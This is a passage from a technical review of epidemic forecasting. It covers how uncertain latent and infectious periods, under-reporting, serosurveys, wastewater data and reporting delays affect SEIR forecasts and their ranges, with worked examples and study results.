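Nobody can see when a person becomes infectious, so estimates of σ and γ rest largely on events that people can date, mainly exposure, the start of symptoms, and a test or recovery. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) defines the incubation period as the time from exposure to symptoms, and the serial interval as the time between the start of symptoms in one person and in someone they infected.

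Epidemiologists estimate the incubation period from patients whose exposure they can date. They estimate the serial interval from pairs of patients found through contact tracing or in households, and often use it in place of the generation interval because symptom dates are easier to find than infection dates. In the SEIR model, the mean generation interval is the latent period, 1/σ, plus the infectious period, 1/γ. A forecaster with a mean generation interval of 10 days and a latent period of 5 days therefore gets an infectious period of 5 days by subtraction, and any error in the latent period carries over to the infectious period.

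Published estimates of the incubation period are easy to mistake for latent periods, but the two can differ in either direction. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, note that people transmit before symptoms whenever the generation interval is shorter than the infector's incubation period. For a disease like COVID-19, the latent period is therefore often shorter than the incubation period. Elderd, Dukic and Dwyer (2006), in *Uncertainty in predictions of disease spread and public health responses to bioterrorism*, found little evidence that smallpox patients are infectious between the first fever and the rash, so they added that stage, about 2.3 days, to the latent period, making it longer than the incubation period. If the worked region's 5-day latent period were really an incubation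 period, and people became infectious after 3 days, a forecast with an imported β would be about 31% too low.

Even the correct interval is hard to measure during an outbreak. Charniga and colleagues describe three biases:

- **Right truncation.** The records contain only people whose second event has already happened. Someone infected four days ago is in a list of patients only if the symptoms took less than four days to appear, so long delays are missing. In one analysis of early COVID-19 data, the mean incubation period was 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with it. The first figure implied that a 10-day quarantine would catch 99% of cases, and the second implied 14 days. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the mean can come out as much as 50% too low.
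- **Growth-phase bias**, which Charniga and colleagues call dynamical bias. Investigators who start from people who have just fallen ill and ask when they were exposed will find too many recent exposures, because recent infections outnumber older ones. In a shrinking epidemic, they find too few.
- **Censoring.** Patients remember a day or a range of days, not an hour. Ignoring this distorts the estimated spread of the delays, and correcting for it at only one end of the interval biases the mean. Charniga and colleagues also warn against simply using the midpoint of the possible dates.

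Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, distinguish the intrinsic generation interval, which models need, from the intervals that contact tracers observe looking forward or backward in time. When tracers look backward from people infected today, an interval of a days is weighted by e^(−ra), where r is the daily growth rate, so long intervals are under-represented in a growing epidemic. In the worked region, where r is 0.10, this growth-phase bias would give tracers a mean of 6.7 days when the true mean is 10. A forecaster who split 6.7 days equally between the latent and infectious periods and refitted the model would get an R0 of 1.78 instead of 2.25, and a final size of 72% instead of 85%.

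Correcting for both right truncation and growth-phase bias early in an outbreak can make the estimated delays too long, because both corrections lengthen the same shortened delays. Charniga and colleagues recommend following groups of people forward from infection and correcting only for truncation.

### Why the mean is not enough

Two diseases can have the same mean periods and the same growth rate but different reproduction numbers. Park and colleagues approximate the generation interval by a gamma distribution with mean T and dispersion κ, the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. Then

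$$R_0 = (1 + \kappa r T)^{1/\kappa}$$

In the worked region, rT is 1. R0 is then 2.0 if generation intervals follow an exponential distribution (κ = 1), 2.25 in the SEIR model with two equal periods (κ = 0.5), and 2.72 if everyone has the same interval (κ close to 0). Wallinga and Lipsitch prove that this last value, e^(rT), is an upper limit on R0 for a growing epidemic, whatever the shape of the distribution.

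The assumed shape of the generation interval distribution changes R0 little for a fast disease and a lot for a slow one. Wallinga and Lipsitch combined the growth rate of the 1918 flu in American cities, 0.20 a day, with generation intervals from a Japanese household study, which averaged 2.85 days. R0 was 1.65 for the SEIR model, 1.73 for the observed distribution and at most 1.77 for any distribution with the same mean. For hepatitis C, with a generation interval of about 20 years, R0 is 2.9 with an exponential distribution and 6.8 with a fixed interval.

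Wearing and colleagues varied the two periods separately by splitting the exposed state into m stages and the infectious state into n stages. More stages make the durations more alike from person to person. Their formula, with r for the growth rate, is

$$R_0 = \frac{r\left(1+\frac{r}{m\sigma}\right)^m}{\gamma\left[1-\left(1+\frac{r}{n\gamma}\right)^{-n}\right]}$$

For the worked region, fixing everyone's latent period at exactly 5 days raises R0 from 2.25 to 2.47. Fixing only the infectious period at 5 days lowers it to 1.91, and fixing both gives 2.10. A fixed infectious period lowers R0 because people who are infectious for exactly 5 days infect others 2.5 days in, on average. With exponential durations, that average is 5 days, because a few people stay infectious for much longer and cause many of the infections. *Anchoring the mean generation time in the SEIR to mitigate biases* uses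 the fact that the mean generation time depends on the mean latent period but not on the shape of the latent-period distribution. In its simulations, models with the wrong latent-period distribution still reproduced much the same course of infections.

Wearing and colleagues state in their abstract that assuming exponential periods always leads to an underestimate of R0, but their results section limits this to rapidly growing epidemics. The worked region confirms the limit, since the exponential model gives an R0 of 2.25 and the model with fixed periods gives 2.10. When the model is refitted, the choice of periods causes an error only in R0. When β is instead imported at 0.45, switching from exponential to fixed periods raises the growth rate to 0.11 and increases the day-14 forecast by about 15%.

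### Why the recovery rate is a local number

The recovery rate γ includes everyone who stops infecting others, even those who stop because they isolate, so it depends on a region's rules as well as on the disease. Suppose people in the worked region would naturally be infectious for 10 days, but isolation removes another 10% of infectious people each day. Then γ is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the mean infectious period is 5 days. In a neighbouring region with the same virus, the same β and no isolation, γ is 0.1 and R0 is 4.5. Daily cases there rise from 200 to about 1,730 in two weeks, more than twice as many as in the worked region.

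The assumed distribution of infectious periods also affects how much isolation appears to achieve. Wearing and colleagues found that models with exponentially distributed periods exaggerate the benefit, because isolation cuts short the few very long infections in such models. Real infectious periods vary less. A model fitted where isolation was strict can therefore have a recovery rate γ that is too high when applied to another region, and can also overestimate how much isolation would help there.

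Measured generation times also differ widely between variants. *Estimating the generation time for SARS-CoV-2 transmission using United States household data* put the mean at 3.5 days for Omicron in American households, compared with 4.7 days for Delta, 5.5 for Alpha and 5.9 for the original virus in earlier studies of British households. It lists changes in the virus, immunity and behaviour as possible causes but does not determine which is responsible. At an R0 of 2.25, cases in an SEIR model with equal exposed and infectious periods double every 4.1 days if the generation time is 5.9 days, and every 2.4 days if it is 3.5 days.

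Recovery times also depend on who falls ill and how the region records cases. Bardelli (2021), in *Inference on COVID-19 Epidemiological Parameters Using Bayesian Survival Analysis*, analysed the time from first positive test to recovery or death in the Italian province of Pavia. The 95% credible interval for the mean was 31 to 34 days in the first wave and 23 to 24 days in the second. By age, the interval was 17 to 19 days for people under 25 and 29 to 33 days for those over 75. Bardelli attributes the long first-wave times partly to poor records from an overwhelmed health service, and the later fall to better treatment. These figures are poor direct estimates of the mean infectious period, 1/γ, because people can test positive after they stop being infectious.

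### Fixed rates compared with uncertain rates

Elderd and colleagues tested how treating the rates in an SEIR model as known affects estimates of R0. They fitted the model to deaths in 13 historical smallpox epidemics, first with only R0 and the random error uncertain, then with all the rates uncertain and starting ranges taken from clinical studies. For populations with earlier exposure to smallpox, allowing all the rates to vary hardly changed the median R0, from 7.3 to 7.1, but made its distribution much wider, with a 95% credible interval of 5.0 to 15.3. For previously unexposed populations in the Americas, the median rose from 14.7 to about 18, with an interval of 5.9 to 59.5.

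They then included the full uncertainty in a forecast for a city of 10 million after a smallpox attack. With the estimates from previously exposed populations, vaccinating only the contacts of cases would most likely lead to about 100,000 more deaths than vaccinating everyone. The chance that the difference would exceed 200,000 was at least 17%. A forecast with fixed rates would have understated the chance of such extreme results.

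For COVID-19, Park and colleagues pooled seven early Wuhan studies and estimated a growth rate of 0.17 a day (95% interval 0.12 to 0.25), a mean generation interval of 8.5 days (7.6 to 9.6) and a dispersion of 0.50 (0.26 to 1.10). Letting all three vary gave an R0 of 3.0, with a range of 2.1 to 4.6. The table uses their gamma formula to show how much each input contributes when the other two stay at their medians.

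| Uncertain input | Range for R0 |
|---|---|
| Growth rate only | 2.3 to 4.3 |
| Mean generation interval only | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| Dispersion only | 2.4 to 3.4 |
| All three | 2.1 to 4.6 |
| Growth rate only, with an interval four times narrower | 2.8 to 3.3 |

Early on, most of the uncertainty in R0 came from the growth rate. Once more data have made the growth rate estimate more precise, as in the last row, the generation interval contributes at least as much. If a forecaster keeps that interval fixed, the range for R0 narrows as cases accumulate, even though knowledge of the interval has not improved. None of the seven studies had allowed for uncertainty in the dispersion, and all but one had a narrower range for R0 than the pooled estimate.

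Fixing a rate can still improve the central forecast if the value comes from local patients. Bardelli forecast two weeks of the first wave in Pavia from data up to 15 April 2020, using a model with no exposed state. When the fit had to estimate γ along with β and a function describing social contacts, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 80.15. Fixing γ at the inverse of the local patients' mean recovery time reduced the error to 39.24, because many combinations of β and γ fit the early counts equally well. This is a single forecast, and the patient records run to January 2021, so a forecaster in April 2020 would not have had all of them. Because Bardelli treated γ as a constant, the forecast also leaves out uncertainty about recovery.

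## What does under-reporting do to a forecast and its range?

If a region reports a steady share of its infections, the size of that share barely affects a two-week forecast of reported cases, but it strongly affects forecasts of infections, hospital beds and the date of the peak. If the share changes during the period covered by the fitting data, even the two-week forecast of reported cases can be wrong by a factor of two, and the usual error range does not account for this.

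### Why a constant reported fraction cancels

Let X(t) be the number of new infections on day t and C(t) the number of reported cases. Leaving aside late reports, C(t) = ρX(t). While infections grow exponentially,

$$C(t) = \rho X(0)e^{rt} = C(0)e^{rt}$$

The forecast depends on the reported fraction ρ and the starting infections X(0) only through their product, which is today's reported count. On a logarithmic scale, ρ moves the whole case curve up or down without changing its slope. The worked region's day-14 forecast is therefore 811 reported cases a day whether today's 200 cases represent 500 infections or 2,000.

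Because ρ cancels, case counts from the growth phase contain almost no information about it. *Evaluating undercounts in epidemics* criticises a published method for estimating hidden cases from the counts on successive days. If cases multiply by λ each day, the method's upper limit for ρ is 1/(1 + λ), whatever the true value of ρ. In the worked example, λ is 1.105, so the limit is 0.475, and it would be the same if the region reported 90% of its infections.

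### Where the reported fraction stops cancelling

During exponential growth, total past infections equal today's new infections divided by the growth rate r. At ρ = 0.4, the example region has had 5,000 infections, or 0.5% of its people. At ρ = 0.1, it has had 20,000, or 2%. With the same R0, the second epidemic is ln(4)/0.10, or about 14 days, ahead of the first. The table shows both cases, run through the SEIR equations with β = 0.45.

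| | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| New infections today | 500 | 2,000 |
| Already infected | 0.5% | 2% |
| Reported cases a day, day 14 | about 780 | about 700 |
| New infections a day, day 14 | about 2,000 | about 7,000 |
| Peak of new infections | about day 51 | about day 37 |
| Reported cases a day at the peak | about 8,500 | about 2,100 |
| Total reported cases, uncontrolled epidemic | about 340,000 | about 85,000 |

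By day 14, the epidemic with more hidden infections has begun to slow because fewer people are still susceptible, but the two forecasts of reported cases differ by only about 10%. Their peak dates differ by two weeks, and their final totals of reported cases differ fourfold, although about 85% of the population catches the disease either way.

The effect of under-reporting on a forecast of hospital beds depends on where the hospital ratio comes from. Suppose a forecaster uses a figure from elsewhere that 1 in 100 infections leads to a hospital admission. The infections of day 14 then lead to about 20 admissions if ρ is 0.4 and about 70 if it is 0.1. Using the region's own ratio of admissions to reported cases avoids most of this error, because ρ cancels again.

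### When the reported fraction changes

If ρ varies over time, the growth rate of reported cases has two parts:

$$\text{growth of reported cases} = r + \frac{1}{\rho}\frac{d\rho}{dt}$$

Suppose the worked region expanded testing during the 14 days of data used for the fit, so that ρ doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. The doubling adds ln(2)/14, or about 0.05, to the daily growth rate of reported cases, so they grow at 0.10 a day while infections grow at 0.05. If testing then levels off, there will be about 405 reported cases on day 14 of the forecast instead of the predicted 811. The fit also overestimates R0, giving 2.25 instead of about 1.57.

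If ρ changes by a factor k over a fitting window of w days and then stays constant, a forecast h days ahead is wrong by a factor of k^(h/w). In this example the forecast is double what it should be after two weeks and four times what it should be after four. The forecast of reported cases would be right if testing kept expanding at the same pace, but that could last only about 18 days, when ρ would reach 1. The forecast can also be too low. If laboratories are overwhelmed and ρ halves during the window, infections are really growing at 0.15 a day, and the forecast of 811 is half the number of cases that would be reported if ρ then stayed constant.

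Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*, used simulated SEIR epidemics in a population of one million to test how changes in testing affect estimates of R0 and Rt. In the baseline, each true case had a constant 10% chance of being tested, and the estimate of R0 was unbiased. The estimate was too high when that chance rose steadily from day 20 to day 60, and too low when it fell. An abrupt change in testing rules on day 40 temporarily made the estimate of Rt wrong by up to a factor of two. A change of case definition, like Hubei's in February 2020, has the same kind of effect.

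Pitzer and colleagues suggest watching the share of tests that come back positive, because it shifts when the reported fraction shifts. But the share also falls when testing capacity grows faster than the epidemic, which need not bias the estimates. They recommend fitting the model once to positive cases and once to total tests, and treating the two results as rough bounds. This method can't correct for changes in how long test results take to arrive.

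Even the worked region's widest range, 633 to 989, does not include the outcome of 405. A forecaster who is 95% sure that ρ at most halved or doubled during the window should publish a range of about 390 to 1,680. Without information about testing, a forecaster has little basis for a narrower range.

### The noise from counting only some infections

Even a constant ρ adds chance to the data. If each of X infections independently has a probability ρ of entering the counts, the reported number follows a binomial distribution with mean ρX and variance ρ(1 − ρ)X. Statisticians call this binomial thinning. The scatter relative to the mean is

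$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho X}}$$

With X = 500 infections, the relative scatter in the reported count is 5.5% at a reporting rate of ρ = 0.4, 13% at ρ = 0.1 and 44% at ρ = 0.01, where only about five cases are reported. The expected reported count is ρX, so low reporting does the most harm when there are few infections, as in small regions and at the start or end of an outbreak. Two regions that each report 200 cases have similar relative scatter even if their reporting rates differ (5.5% at ρ = 0.4 and 6.7% at ρ = 0.1).

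Real reports are not independent, because one laboratory's backlog or one clinic's closure affects many cases together. Spannaus, Papamarkou and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring the spread of COVID-19*, therefore add a term:

$$\text{variance} = \rho(1-\rho)X + (\rho X\eta)^2$$

The extra scatter η doesn't shrink as counts rise. For day 14 in the worked region, with η = 0.1, the binomial part has a standard deviation of 22 cases and the extra part has one of 81. If r is known exactly, the range is 768 to 854 cases with the binomial part alone and 646 to 976 with both.

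Thinning also causes a bias in models that predict each count from the previous one, as many machine-learning forecasters do. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) shows that fitting such an autoregressive model without allowing for under-reporting underestimates the reproduction rate φ, the average number of new cases that each of the last period's cases produces. The bias gets worse as reporting falls. When most infections are missing from last week's count, that count is a poor guide to this week's, and the fit puts too many cases down to a constant background. For counts hovering around a steady average, a standard regression would estimate

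$$\hat\phi = \frac{\phi\rho}{1-\phi^2(1-\rho)}$$

A true φ of 0.8 then looks like 0.52 at ρ = 0.4 and 0.19 at ρ = 0.1. This bias is much smaller in a fast-growing epidemic, because growth accounts for most of the variation in the counts, so it doesn't contradict the cancellation above. The bias matters most for endemic diseases and quiet periods.

### Letting the model estimate the reported fraction

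Spannaus and colleagues tried to estimate a changing reporting rate, ρ, from case counts. They fitted SIR and SEIR models to weekly COVID-19 cases in New York and Tennessee from March to August 2020, each with either a constant or a time-varying ρ, and forecast the week starting 31 August. The time-varying ρ gave a narrower range and a closer central forecast in three of the four comparisons, but no clear improvement for the SIR model in New York. All the 75% ranges contained the outcome. Because the study covers only one forecast date and two states, it is thin evidence about accuracy or coverage.

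The fits show how easily a change in reporting can be confused with a change in transmission. When Tennessee's cases dipped in April, the model with a constant reporting rate attributed the dip to a fall in transmission, while the flexible model attributed much of it to a fall in reporting. Spannaus and colleagues say they have no evidence for choosing between the two. They also found that reporting rose over time in both states. This is plausible, but their printed equation for the reporting rate has a built-in upward drift, so if they used it as printed, some of the rise came from the model.

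New York had an estimated 530,411 cases between 1 March and 24 May, against 383,560 reported. The 95% range of 403,285 to 900,077 implies that between 43% and 95% of cases were reported. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) cites a far lower estimate for COVID-19, 13% through September 2020. The two figures may not cover the same places, but the gap is large enough to make New York's range look too narrow.

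In *A comparison of five epidemiological models for transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in India*, Purkayastha, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2021) trained the models on data from 15 March to 15 October 2020 and tested them on the rest of the year. Three of the models estimated total infections as well as reported ones. India had reported 8.18 million cases by 31 October.

| Model | Main evidence on hidden infections | Total infections by 31 October (95% range) | Total divided by reported |
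|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | Reported deaths and an assumed fatality ratio | 37 million (25 to 59) | 4.5 |
| SEIR-fansy | Cases, recoveries, deaths and test errors | 59 million (57 to 62) | 7.3 |
| SAPHIRE | Cases and an assumed initial reporting rate | 578 million (46 to 1,134) | 70.7 |

Over the whole test period, the three under-reporting factors were about 4, 7 and 65. The SAPHIRE model, which had the largest factor, also had the smallest average error in forecasting cumulative reported cases, at 2.25%, compared with 2.29% for SEIR-fansy. Cumulative counts are easy to forecast, since the December total was only 26% above October's. But the result is also what the cancellation would produce, so accuracy on reported cases is not evidence that a model has the right number of infections.

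Each under-reporting factor depends heavily on an assumption. SAPHIRE started from a reporting rate of 10%. When Purkayastha and colleagues raised that starting rate from 7% to 14%, the factor fell from 117 to 0.07, which is impossible because a factor below 1 means fewer infections than reported cases. The ICM model infers infections from deaths, assuming that 0.1% of infected people die. Purkayastha and colleagues also tried 0.4% and 1%, which hardly changed the fit or Rt but changed total infections. A fatality ratio of 0.4% would cut the infections to roughly a quarter, bringing the factor close to 1. SEIR-fansy has the narrowest range of the three, but its estimate of hidden infections also varied substantially when they changed its fixed parameters.

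### Serosurveys

A serosurvey tests a sample of people for antibodies, which show past infection whether or not the person was ever tested while ill. *Data-driven mechanistic framework with stratified immunity and effective transmissibility* estimates the reported fraction between two surveys, at times t0 and t1, as

$$\rho = \frac{C(t_1)-C(t_0)}{P\,[\,p(t_1)-p(t_0)\,]}$$

where C is the running total of reported cases, P the population and p the share of people with evidence of infection. The result is an average over the period between the surveys. Antibodies fade and tests vary in sensitivity, so the study calculated changing rates only up to January 2021. It then assumed a constant rate until home tests became widely available, and adjusted for them from October 2021 using a separate survey.

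Early in an epidemic, a serosurvey gives only a rough estimate of the reporting rate, ρ. Suppose the worked region tests 2,000 people today and finds 10 positive, the expected 0.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is 0.24% to 0.92%. With 2,000 cases reported so far, ρ could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.83, even assuming a perfect test. If 1 in 200 uninfected people tested positive by mistake, a region with no infections would also produce about 10 positives.

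Agreement between models is also weaker evidence of accuracy when they share a survey-based reporting rate ρ. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) took its reporting rates for US COVID-19 cases from CovidEstim, a slower model that uses serosurvey data. The two models' estimates of Rt were always within 0.1 of each other. This agreement is good evidence that the faster calculation works, but it can't reveal an error in the shared reporting rates.

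### Wastewater

Infected people shed virus into sewers whether or not they take a test, so virus concentrations in wastewater follow infections even when testing changes. *Jointly estimating epidemiological dynamics of Covid-19 from case and wastewater data* fits case and wastewater data together for New Zealand, where the fraction of infections reported changed as self-administered tests replaced laboratory ones, immunity made illness milder and people grew tired of testing. According to the paper, the gold standard is to regularly test a representative sample of people for current infection, but few countries do this.

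*Wastewater-based reproduction rates for epidemic curve reconstruction* combines wastewater data with binomial thinning and lets the reported fraction, ρ, drift from week to week. It calculates each week's reproduction rate as the ratio of that week's fitted wastewater level to the previous week's. The amount of virus shed per infection is poorly known, but if it stays constant it cancels in this ratio, just as a constant ρ cancels in a ratio of case counts. Wastewater data are therefore useful for detecting changes in ρ but poor for measuring its level. In the example of expanding testing, wastewater levels would have doubled over the 14 days while cases quadrupled, revealing that ρ had doubled.

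Wastewater readings are less reliable for a small region. *The impact of signal variability on COVID-19 epidemic growth rate estimation* (Colman and Kao, 2025) used samples from across Scotland and found that local readings vary widely over short periods, although national ones agree well with other indicators. *Wastewater-based reproduction numbers and projections of COVID-19 cases*, a study of three areas in Japan, found the noisiest readings in the area with the fewest people.

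### Deaths

Health services usually count deaths more completely than infections, so forecasters often estimate infections by dividing deaths by an assumed fatality ratio. The Ebola outbreak that the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared in May 2026 shows the value and limits of this method. McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026) estimated the outbreak's size on 20 May from suspected deaths, and again from two infected travellers detected in Uganda. Both methods gave about 400 to 900 cases, when laboratories in the country had confirmed eight, and they could not rule out more than 1,000 with either method.

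Four days later the country had 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths. To account for this uncertainty, Mooring, Koval and colleagues of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran their model for 50, 100 and 200 deaths (*Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, 2026). If health workers isolated 70% of patients, about 6% of simulations starting from 50 deaths reached 10,000 cases by 22 August, compared with 42% of those starting from 200 deaths. The report's summary gives only the 6% figure, as about one in 20.

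Nobody knows for certain whether the outbreak had reached 10,000 cases by then. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may be 3 times larger than official count* (2026) gives 5,105 confirmed cases on 20 August and modelled estimates of 10,000 to 15,000 from the country's research institute and its partners. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention put detection at 30 to 40%, which would imply 12,800 to 17,000 cases. Scoring a forecast of true infections requires an estimate of the detected fraction, ρ, which has its own error range.

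Deaths can go unreported too. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), 452 of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to 17 November happened outside treatment centres, where they are easier to miss. Daily Sabah's *Ebola death toll in Congo far higher than official figures suggest* (2026) reports that gravediggers in the city of Bunia were burying far more people than the official Ebola records could explain. If deaths are missed, an estimate of infections based on recorded deaths would be too low.

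### Putting an uncertain reported fraction into the range

The usual method is to draw many values of ρ from a distribution that reflects the evidence, run the model with each, and publish the spread of the results. When ρ varies over the serosurvey's range of 0.22 to 0.83, the worked region's day-14 forecast of reported cases varies only from about 760 to 800 a day, but its forecast of new infections varies from about 960 to 3,500 a day. A forecaster who publishes both therefore needs a much wider range for infections than for reported cases.

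These draws must also allow for drift since the last survey and over the forecast itself. The wastewater study models drift as a random walk in log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), a scale that keeps ρ between 0 and 1. If a typical weekly step on that scale is 0.2, a survey that measured ρ at exactly 0.4 nine weeks ago leaves a 95% range of 0.17 to 0.68 today. Even if ρ is known to be 0.4 today, two weeks of future drift at the same rate put it between 0.28 and 0.54, and the day-14 forecast between about 560 and 1,090 reported cases a day. Future drift alone therefore gives a wider range than 633 to 989.

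At the end of an outbreak, ρ directly affects the decision about when the emergency response team can leave, because a few hidden cases can restart transmission. Ogi-Gittins, Polonsky and colleagues (2025) studied a 2018 Ebola outbreak of 54 recorded cases in the Congo's Équateur Province in *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak*. For each assumed ρ, they simulated many possible histories of true cases that fitted both the reported counts and a transmission model. From these they calculated the probability of any further cases if the team left. The table shows the first week in which that probability fell below 5%.

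| Assumed reported fraction | Team could leave |
|---|---|
| 1 (every case reported) | 23 July |
| 0.8 | 6 August |
| 0.5 | 27 August |

The real team left on 24 July, which was safe by this rule only if the region had reported nearly every case. Ogi-Gittins and colleagues then averaged the probability over reporting rates ρ from 0.5 to 1, weighted by plausibility, with a mean of 0.75. At the 5% threshold, this gave 13 August, the same date as fixing ρ at 0.75. At a 1% threshold, it gave 3 September instead of 27 August. As the weeks pass without a case, more of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that reporting is very poor, so a single average value of ρ is least adequate for the most cautious decisions.

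## What does reporting delay do to a forecast and its range?

Reporting delay makes case counts for the most recent days too low, because some cases have not yet been recorded. A forecast fitted to the uncorrected counts starts too low and rises too slowly, and its range is centred on the wrong values. Forecasters can correct the counts with simple arithmetic if they know how quickly reports usually arrive. An error in the assumed delay can distort the forecast more than random variation in the counts does, and many published ranges don't account for it.

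### How delay reshapes the counts

A case reaches the record only after a person develops symptoms, seeks care and takes a test, and someone enters the result. *Nowcast-It*, which presents a toolbox for correcting surveillance data, gives typical delays of several days for flu and Ebola, months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS.

The delay distribution describes how these waits vary. It gives, for each d, the share p_d of eventual reports that arrive d days after the event. Let N(t) be the number of day t's cases that will ever be reported. The number of reports arriving on day t is then

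$$C(t) = \sum_{d} p_d\, N(t-d)$$

Each day's reports are a weighted sum, or convolution, of the cases from several earlier days. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2024) base the correction method in *Reporting delays* on this convolution, which assumes that the delay distribution does not change over time.

While cases grow exponentially at rate r, the equation simplifies to

$$C(t) = N(t)\sum_{d} p_d\, e^{-rd}$$

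The sum is a constant, so it cancels in a forecast of reports just as a constant reported fraction does. Forecasters who count cases by date of report can therefore ignore a steady delay. Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026) note in *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations* that earlier multi-team forecasting projects avoided the problem by counting this way, but object that it blurs recent trends. If transmission falls today and reports take a week, the counts keep rising for a week.

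Counting by date of report also makes the forecast wrong when the delay changes. Suppose the delay falls steadily from 7 days to 3 over a 14-day fitting window because laboratories have sped up. If cases grow at 0.10 a day, reports grow at 0.10 × (1 + 4/14), or 0.129 a day. With 200 reports arriving today, the forecast for two weeks ahead is about 1,210 a day. If the delay then stays at 3 days, the actual figure would be about 630, because the extra reports stop and growth returns to 0.10 a day.

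### The false decline at the end of the series

A region can instead count cases by the date of the event, usually symptom onset, a test or a hospital admission. Suppose the region in the worked example now reports 60% of a day's eventual cases on the day itself, 80% by the next day, 90% by the day after that, 95% by the third day and 100% by the fourth. Cases are still growing at a rate of 0.10 a day. The table shows the region's records as of today.

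| Cases from | Same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later | 4 days later | Reported so far | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days ago | 80 | 27 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 134 | 134 |
| 3 days ago | 89 | 30 | 15 | 7 | | 141 | 148 |
| 2 days ago | 98 | 33 | 16 | | | 147 | 164 |
| Yesterday | 109 | 36 | | | | 145 | 181 |
| Today | 120 | | | | | 120 | 200 |

Epidemiologists call this layout a reporting triangle because its lower right corner is empty. The counts reported so far seem to have peaked two days ago and then fallen, but the eventual totals rise every day. The same effect, right truncation, also shortens early estimates of the incubation period.

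If F(d) is the share of reports that arrive within d days, the apparent growth rate between a day that is d + 1 days old and the one after it is

$$r + \ln\frac{F(d)}{F(d+1)}$$

From yesterday to today, the apparent growth rate is 0.10 + ln(0.6/0.8), or −0.19 a day. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the last seven days' counts gives a growth rate of 0.026 a day instead of 0.10, and a day-14 forecast of about 200 cases a day instead of 811.

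In the German hospital data that Wolffram and colleagues studied, the first release for a given week included about 75% of the admissions for severe respiratory infections that were eventually reported. An apparent fall at the end of the series became a continued rise after revisions.

The false decline is most dangerous when an outbreak really is ending. Bajaj, Thompson and Lambert (2025), in *A renewal-equation approach to estimating R_t and infectious disease case counts*, simulated a waning Ebola epidemic with an average reporting delay of 10 days and no reported cases in the last week. They projected it forward 1,000 times and counted the projections with no cases 50 days later. The uncorrected counts gave an 86% chance that the epidemic would be over, compared with 71% for the complete counts. Both calculations used the true reproduction number, so the missing reports alone caused the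 difference. When they estimated the missing cases and the reproduction number, and included the uncertainty in both, the chance was 67%.

### Filling in the triangle

A nowcast estimates what the incomplete counts will be once the late reports arrive. The simplest widely used method, the chain ladder, comes from insurance, where companies must set money aside for accidents that have happened but have not yet been claimed for. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, turned the chain ladder into a software package for health agencies.

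The method fills the triangle one column at a time. In the table, the four earlier days had 376 same-day reports and 126 that arrived one day late, a ratio of 0.335. At that ratio, today's 120 same-day reports should be followed by about 40 more tomorrow. The next column has 44 reports, compared with 357 that had arrived by then, which adds about 20. The last two columns add about 10 each, so the nowcast for today is 200.

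A forecaster who knows the delay distribution can estimate the final count by dividing the count so far by the share that has usually arrived by then, here 120 / 0.6 = 200.

If 120 cases are on record and each case is assumed to have a 60% chance of having been reported by now, the nowcast (the estimate of the eventual total) is 200. The count so far has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 6.9. Dividing by 0.6 gives the nowcast a standard deviation of about 12 and a 95% range of about 177 to 223. But if the true share is 50%, the nowcast should be 240, which is more than three standard deviations higher. In a region with ten times as many cases, chance variation in the count would produce an error of only about 2%, while the wrong share would still produce one of 17%.

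Forecasters can get a more realistic range from the errors of past nowcasts. Johnson and colleagues rerun their nowcast as of many earlier dates, compare each result with the reports that later arrived, and fit a negative binomial distribution to the differences. The range then reflects ordinary changes in reporting speed as well as counting noise, provided such changes occurred in the period they used. For German COVID-19 admissions from November 2021 to April 2022, their 95% ranges contained 96% of outcomes and their 50% ranges contained 55%.

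### Passing the uncertainty on to the forecast

A forecaster who replaces a reported count of 120 with a nowcast of 200, then fits a model as if 200 had been observed, ignores the nowcast's uncertainty. It is better to draw many plausible completed histories, make a forecast from each, and combine the results. The variance of the combined forecast is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. Using a single corrected series leaves out the second term.

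Wolffram and colleagues drew 39 completed histories from the nowcast and fed each one into the forecasting model. The method works for any model that takes recent counts as input, including a neural network, because the model doesn't need changing.

In the worked region, small errors in the last few days grow as the forecast extends them. Suppose the forecaster corrects the counts with the right delay distribution and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the last seven days. Counting noise in the incomplete days alone then gives a 95% range of about 630 to 1,040 reported cases a day on day 14. A change in reporting speed that the forecaster hasn't noticed does more damage:

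| Share actually reported on the day, 1, 2 and 3 days later | Share the forecaster assumes | Day-14 forecast (correct figure 811) |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% | the same | 811 |
| 50%, 70%, 85%, 95% | 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% | about 450 |
| 70%, 90%, 95%, 100% | 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% | about 1,350 |

The forecaster therefore needs to draw a new delay distribution for each completed history, as well as new counts.

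*Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling* (Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle, 2022) measured part of this effect on dengue fever in Puerto Rico from 1990 to 2009. When the researchers divided each recent count by the share of cases usually reported by that point and treated the result as observed data, their 95% prediction intervals contained around 65% of outcomes. When they instead drew many possible completed case histories, the intervals contained nearly 90%. Both methods held the reporting shares fixed, so uncertainty about the delays may account for some of the remaining shortfall. The researchers suggested drawing the shares as well but did not test this.

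### How much correction improves forecasts

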